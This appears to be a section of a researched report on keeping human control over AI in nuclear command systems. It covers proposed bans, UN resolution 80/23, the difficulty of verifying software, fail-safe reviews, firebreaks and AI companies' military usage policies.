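Kimball's ban on AI in targeting covers "the selection of nuclear war plan targets" as well as new targets chosen during a nuclear war. The 2023 bill also mentioned targets, but only for weapons that no person controlled. Software could still have drafted a target list for a commander to approve under the bill, which Kimball's ban would not allow.

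It is hard to say where target selection starts. Software already helps to sort the satellite images that American planners use. If it marks a vehicle as a mobile missile launcher and a planner adds the launcher to the target list, both have contributed to the choice. A ban that counted detection as selection would outlaw existing practice, but a narrower ban would leave software with a great deal of influence over the choice.

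Kimball's other limit, that AI warning tools stay "physically disconnected from nuclear launch authority", means in practice that no cable or radio link would run from them to the equipment that sends launch orders. Missile crews still have to report to their commanders, but they can do so through a data diode, which has a light source on one side and only a light detector on the other. Data can leave the missile base but cannot come back through the device, and software cannot change this.

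Applying these four rules to particular uses shows how much they differ.

| Use of AI | Human control over the decision to use | Human control over informing and executing | No AI in target selection | Warning tools disconnected from launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning software launches missiles by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden if it picks the targets | Forbidden |
| Software sends out the president's order with nobody checking it | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed, unless it is also a warning tool |
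| Software alone judges that an attack is under way, and the president decides | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Software summarises intelligence, and staff read only the summary | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed |
| Software proposes targets, and a commander approves them | Allowed | Probably allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |

The fourth row describes what went wrong in the earlier hypothetical crisis, and none of the rules clearly forbids it. To forbid it, a rule would have to require staff to read specific material, such as the original report behind any claim that an attack is imminent.

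### The UN resolution

States without nuclear weapons have tried to make the promises apply more widely. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico drafted a resolution in October 2025, according to the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), and the General Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23.

In the final text of *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly "demands" that states maintain human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. This covers entire systems, including those without AI, and not only the decision to fire. The Assembly also urges nuclear states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It asks them to report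 voluntarily to relevant forums on how they put this into practice, "without prejudice to national security".

Resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so even the demand is not binding. The Assembly also did not ask states to remove AI from nuclear command. It warned of hallucinations, intrusion and automation bias, but also said that AI might help verify disarmament and that researchers should explore this fully.

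The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. About a month earlier, the Assembly's disarmament committee, known as the First Committee, had approved it by 115 votes to 8, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina and Burundi voted against it in the committee, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. Japan, which has suffered nuclear attack but relies on American nuclear protection, also abstained, according to NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025).

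Governments that voted against the resolution did not necessarily oppose human control. France and Britain voted against it even though it quotes their own promise with approval. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, found the result unsurprising, given how nuclear states regard any attempt to regulate their use of the weapons. The resolution also opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and a government that intends to keep its weapons could object to that statement whatever it thinks about AI.

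The United States gave its clearest explanation about a companion resolution on military AI in general. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the US delegation said this resolution risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over a critical technology. The United States had voted for a similar text in 2024. It objected to international rules on AI, so better wording about nuclear command would probably not have won its vote.

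Mennesson and Harjani think the nuclear resolution has at least created an important platform for further talks. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from an Indian think tank, describes the resolution as limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. Both judgements are reasonable, because the resolution gives diplomats an agreed text to cite, but the states that would have to act on it withheld their support.

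Talks continued in 2026, when states and campaigners met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes this as the first such meeting on military AI under UN auspices. Kimball called these exchanges inconclusive. Resolution 80/23 had put AI in nuclear command on the Assembly's agenda for that autumn, but it did not commit anyone to a new text. In October, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. A state can back limits on autonomous weapons while opposing any on AI in nuclear command, which is a separate subject.

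On 4 December 2026, at the first conference to review the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons, the 75 countries committed to abolishing the weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep them under human control. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reported that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

### Russia's objection to undefined terms

Russia has given a more specific reason for resisting international rules, arguing that the terms proposed for them have no clear definition in international law. In comments to the UN in December 2024, it called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint" and said the human decision-maker is responsible for any use of force. But it opposed writing "meaningful human control" into international agreements. It also rejected "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and requirements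 that AI be predictable, reliable, traceable or explainable.

A treaty that required meaningful human control without defining it would not settle whether a state had complied. Suppose a leader approved a strike after reading a machine's assessment for six minutes. The leader's government could say the control was meaningful because the leader had the right to refuse, and a rival could reply that six minutes was too short. Su and colleagues find that countries may equate human control with a human in the loop, a human on the loop or some other arrangement. A treaty that let each state choose its own definition would permit a state to build a system that fires unless somebody stops it.

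But a lack of definitions is a reason to negotiate some, and the American bill of 2023 shows that one can be drafted. Russia voted against a resolution that called for "common understandings" on this subject, and its own assurance that human judgement plays "a decisive role" is no more precise than the phrases it rejects.

Part of the trouble is that "control" describes a relationship between a person and a system, which is hard to define for every case. A list of required actions would be easier to define. States could agree, for example, that any warning assessment given to a leader must come with the readings from each sensor, and that two officers must compare those readings before anyone proposes a launch. Su and colleagues note that states have not yet defined which specific actions must remain under human oversight.

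### Why software is hard to inspect

Even a precise rule needs a way to detect violations. Arms control has worked best with large objects. Kimball proposes that the five nuclear states recognised by the NPT freeze their numbers of strategic launchers. The United States and Russia each have fewer than 800, China has an estimated 550 including empty silos, and France and Britain have about 96 between them. Satellites and other remote intelligence could verify much of this freeze, because missile silos are visible from space, but they could not show which program a computer in a command centre is running.

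An inspector allowed into the command centre would still have to establish several things:

1. The software on display is the software that staff would use in a crisis.
2. Nobody will change it after the inspector leaves.
3. Its output goes only where the host government says it does.
4. It would behave the same way during a real attack.

Cryptography could help inspectors detect changes to the software. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing a single character in the file almost certainly changes the code. A government could give an inspector the hash of its program while keeping the program secret. If the hash was the same a year later, the inspector would know that the file had not changed.

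But a hash can't reveal a second program that the government never declared. It is also a poor guide to a language model's behaviour, which depends on the model's instructions and the documents it receives as well as on the model file. The instructions could have their own hash, but the documents would include intelligence reports, which change by the hour, so the inspector could not approve them in advance.

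Sampling would not help much either. American nuclear command, control and communications comprises about 250 systems, by the estimate mentioned earlier. Suppose an inspector may examine 25 of them at random and would recognise any forbidden AI. If one system contains it, the chance of finding it is 25 ÷ 250, or 10%. If ten systems do, the chance of finding at least one is about:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

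Inspections could therefore discourage a state from using forbidden AI throughout its forces, but they would usually miss a single hidden system, and one such system could be enough to mislead a leader.

Governments also have legitimate reasons to refuse inspections. A rival that learned which model interprets a satellite's data could obtain a similar model and practise deceiving it. If it learned where warning data enters the command system, it would know what to attack first. A government that was keeping its promise would probably refuse too, so refusal is poor evidence of cheating.

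Rules that require people or hardware at particular points are easier to check than rules that exclude software everywhere, because it is usually easier to prove that something is present than that it is absent. Inspectors could not establish that no AI contributed to a president's briefing, but they might be able to confirm that a launch needs two officers with separate keys and that no cable bypasses them. However, inspectors would see these arrangements only in peacetime, and a government could change them in a war.

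Saltini and Pan similarly conclude that states have no simple way to verify existing promises. The proposals most likely to be adopted therefore rely on each state to examine itself.

### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organisation working to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, wants every nuclear state to hold regular fail-safe reviews. These are independent, comprehensive examinations of whether nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States held such a review at the end of the Cold War, before the present concern with AI, and Congress ordered another in its defence act for 2022.

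Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative argued in September 2026 that AI needs a new kind of review. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. AI may undermine all three assumptions. It also affects many systems at once, so reviewers who examine one piece of equipment at a time could miss its effects. Few people know enough to carry out such a review, because those who build the leading models generally do not understand nuclear operations and many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI.

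A government can begin a fail-safe review without a treaty, a foreign inspector or any disclosure to a rival, which is a great practical advantage. Reviewers with security clearances could trace a single satellite report through every office and program on its way to the leader, and record what information was lost. They could also find AI that senior officials do not know about, such as a chatbot that staff have started using for summaries.

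The weakness of such a review is that other states have to trust the reported result. A government might choose friendly reviewers, ignore their findings or announce a review that never took place. Publishing the questions but not the answers would help a little, because a rival could see what a careful review covers and copy it without learning where the other side is vulnerable.

### Numerical limits

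Saltini and Pan's proposed limit on accidental launches sets a result and lets each state decide how to achieve it. They compare this to a regulator requiring that a parachute open above 5,000 feet but letting the manufacturer choose between a ripcord and an automatic device. States could similarly agree that AI must not raise the risk of nuclear use, and each would then show by calculation that its own arrangements met a common limit.

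This avoids some of the problems with definitions, because an accidental launch is easier to define than meaningful control. It would also still apply after changes in technology had made a list of forbidden software obsolete. It suits states with very different forces, which would never agree on a single design.

The limit is very hard to confirm, though. American reactor regulators set a goal in 1986 of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. The limit that Saltini and Pan suggest for nuclear command, one in ten million a year, is stricter still. All the nuclear states together have kept nuclear weapons for roughly 500 country-years. With no known accidental launch in that time, one can be 95% confident only that the average yearly risk per country is below about:

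3 ÷ 500 = 0.6%

That is 60,000 times the proposed limit. The rest would have to be calculated from estimates of how tired officers and frightened leaders behave. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that such methods do not capture human and organisational causes well, and that reactor regulators kept some fixed requirements for that reason. Saltini and Pan would do the same for nuclear command and keep several layers of protection.

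A rival government could not check the calculation without the secret details behind it. The method is more useful for comparing arrangements within one country. If engineers estimate that a new summarising tool triples the chance of a false alarm reaching the president, that comparison may hold even if the estimated probabilities with and without the tool are both wrong by a factor of a hundred. A defence ministry could use this comparison to reject the tool, or to require that each summary come with the sensor readings.

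### Reporting and firebreaks

Kimball proposes adding some outside scrutiny by having nuclear states report regularly to a standing group of government experts. The states would describe the AI tools in their command systems and what they have done to limit the risks, and the group could then consider further restrictions. His proposal builds on the request in resolution 80/23 that states inform relevant forums.

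In the 2026 NPT cycle, the American, Russian and French reports each contain only about a sentence on human control. A useful report would at least include which stages of warning and planning use AI, whether any of it is generative, and when it last had an independent review. None of this would reveal a sensor's weaknesses. Experts could compare answers from year to year and ask about changes, and officials who had to sign a detailed statement would have a reason to find out whether it was true.

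Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear states could also identify specific attributes of AI systems that they find destabilising. Two rivals might agree, for instance, that warning software that updates itself during a crisis is dangerous to both, without either admitting that it has such software. Su and colleagues favour modest goals that states can reach soon, partly to keep the talks going.

The Arms Control Association is working on technical barriers it calls "firebreaks". Kimball describes them as automatic safeguards in command systems that block any action "leading to or resulting in nuclear weapons employment or escalation without human approval". One example is disconnecting warning tools from launch authority.

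How well a firebreak would work depends on what it has to block. A firebreak on the launch order is simple because it has to stop only one kind of message, and hardware can do that. Escalation is much harder to recognise. In the hypothetical crisis, the fatal step was a conventional strike that a person had approved and its planners considered restrained. Software meant to identify such steps would have to judge an enemy's likely reaction, which is the kind of judgement critics do not want to leave to AI.

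A firebreak can also fail by stopping a genuine order from the president. Commanders who feared this might build a bypass, which could become the weakest point in the system. Firebreaks suit the narrow rules better than the wide ones, because they can keep software from launching a missile but can't ensure that a leader has read the right report.

*AI and Nuclear Command*, published by the Arms Control Association in November 2026, describes the task as turning "a broad political principle into operational safeguards" through agreements between states. A launch barrier would be a natural place to start because a cautious state would give up almost nothing by accepting one, but it would leave most of the danger described in the earlier sections.

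### What AI companies forbid

Companies that sell language models to armed forces can set their own conditions. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid customers from using their models to help build nuclear weapons. Those rules are meant to stop terrorists and more states from acquiring such weapons. They don't cover an officer in an existing nuclear state who asks a model to summarize satellite reports.

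In early 2026, Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon over two other limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. McGuire told ChinaTalk that Anthropic argues the technology for autonomous weapons is not ready, but does not reject such weapons permanently.

According to a *Washington Post* report that February, the dispute included a Pentagon official asking Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. A defence official told the newspaper that Amodei had answered, in effect, that the Pentagon could call the company and work it out. Anthropic said this account was false and that it had agreed to the use of Claude for missile defence.

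Whoever is right, the scenario concerned interceptors, not the launch of American nuclear weapons. It still shows a limit of company rules, because nobody could negotiate an exception while a missile was in flight. Any condition that matters in a nuclear crisis has to be in the contract beforehand, and both sides have to interpret it the same way.

OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon at the height of the dispute. The company says that where law or Pentagon policy requires a human to decide, the agreement bars its models from directing autonomous weapons or taking over other high-stakes decisions. This would cover a nuclear launch under current American policy, but the limit would change if the government changed that policy.

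Company rules are also hard to enforce, because a supplier may be unable to see how customers use its model on a secret network. If a developer publishes a model's files, making it an "open-weight" model, anyone can download and run it without the developer's knowledge. A government that disliked one firm's conditions could use such a model or find another supplier. Kimball says the heads of AI companies have a moral responsibility to help but "cannot be counted on", and wants national laws and international agreements instead.

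### Do unverifiable rules bind only the careful?

Sceptics of such agreements argue that a rule nobody can check will restrain only states that would have behaved well anyway. For this reason, Herbert Lin advises governments not to rely on treaties to limit their rivals' AI. A careful state might give up a useful tool while its rival secretly kept one.

Some past arms commitments that could not be checked proved weak. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no system of inspection, and the Soviet Union built a vast secret weapons programme after joining it. A closer parallel is the promise Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin made in January 1994 to stop aiming their long-range missiles at each other's countries. Missile targets are a computer setting, so neither side could check the other's, and crews could have restored the old ones within minutes. The promise improved relations but gave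 little protection.

Supporters of limits reply that states have less reason to cheat on a safety rule than on a ban on a useful weapon. A state that secretly kept germ weapons believed it was gaining a weapon, but one that secretly let unreliable software influence its nuclear decisions would endanger itself, since an accidental launch would probably bring retaliation. Pranay Vaddi values the Biden–Xi statement for showing that "both countries share the same intent".

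A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is also a precedent for commitments without inspections. Each side promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to notify the other at once of any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. Each could decide for itself what improvements were necessary. The agreement relied on the assumption that neither government wanted an accident.

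The shared interest has limits, which a little algebra makes clear. Suppose an AI tool brings a state a military benefit worth *G* a year and adds *p* to the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war. Such a war would cost the state *L* and the rest of the world *W*. A government that considers only its own country will reject the tool if:

*pL* > *G*

The world as a whole would be better off without it if:

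*p*(*L* + *W*) > *G*

Nuclear famine could kill billions of people in countries that took no part in the war, so *W* may be far larger than *L*. Many tools could then be worth the risk for one government but not for the world as a whole. Governments acting in their own interest would give up only the most reckless uses.

Governments may also misjudge *p*, which nobody can measure, and some will value *G* very highly. A state that fears losing its small arsenal in a first strike might accept a considerable risk of accidents to be able to retaliate faster. The sceptics' argument is strongest for such a state, because it would be the most tempted to break a rule and the least likely to admit inspectors.

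The case for unverifiable promises is stronger for the larger nuclear powers, as long as no government relaxes its own precautions because a rival has made such a promise. They give up little by promising not to automate launches, even if the other side cheats, because their submarines could retaliate anyway. They would give up more by promising to keep AI out of targeting or intelligence, and that promise would be easier to break in secret, so it needs better evidence of compliance. The easiest part of the 1971 agreement to extend may be its duty to report accidents. Two governments could promise to tell each other promptly whenever a software fault has put their nuclear forces on alert, and each could check the other's explanation against its own satellite data.
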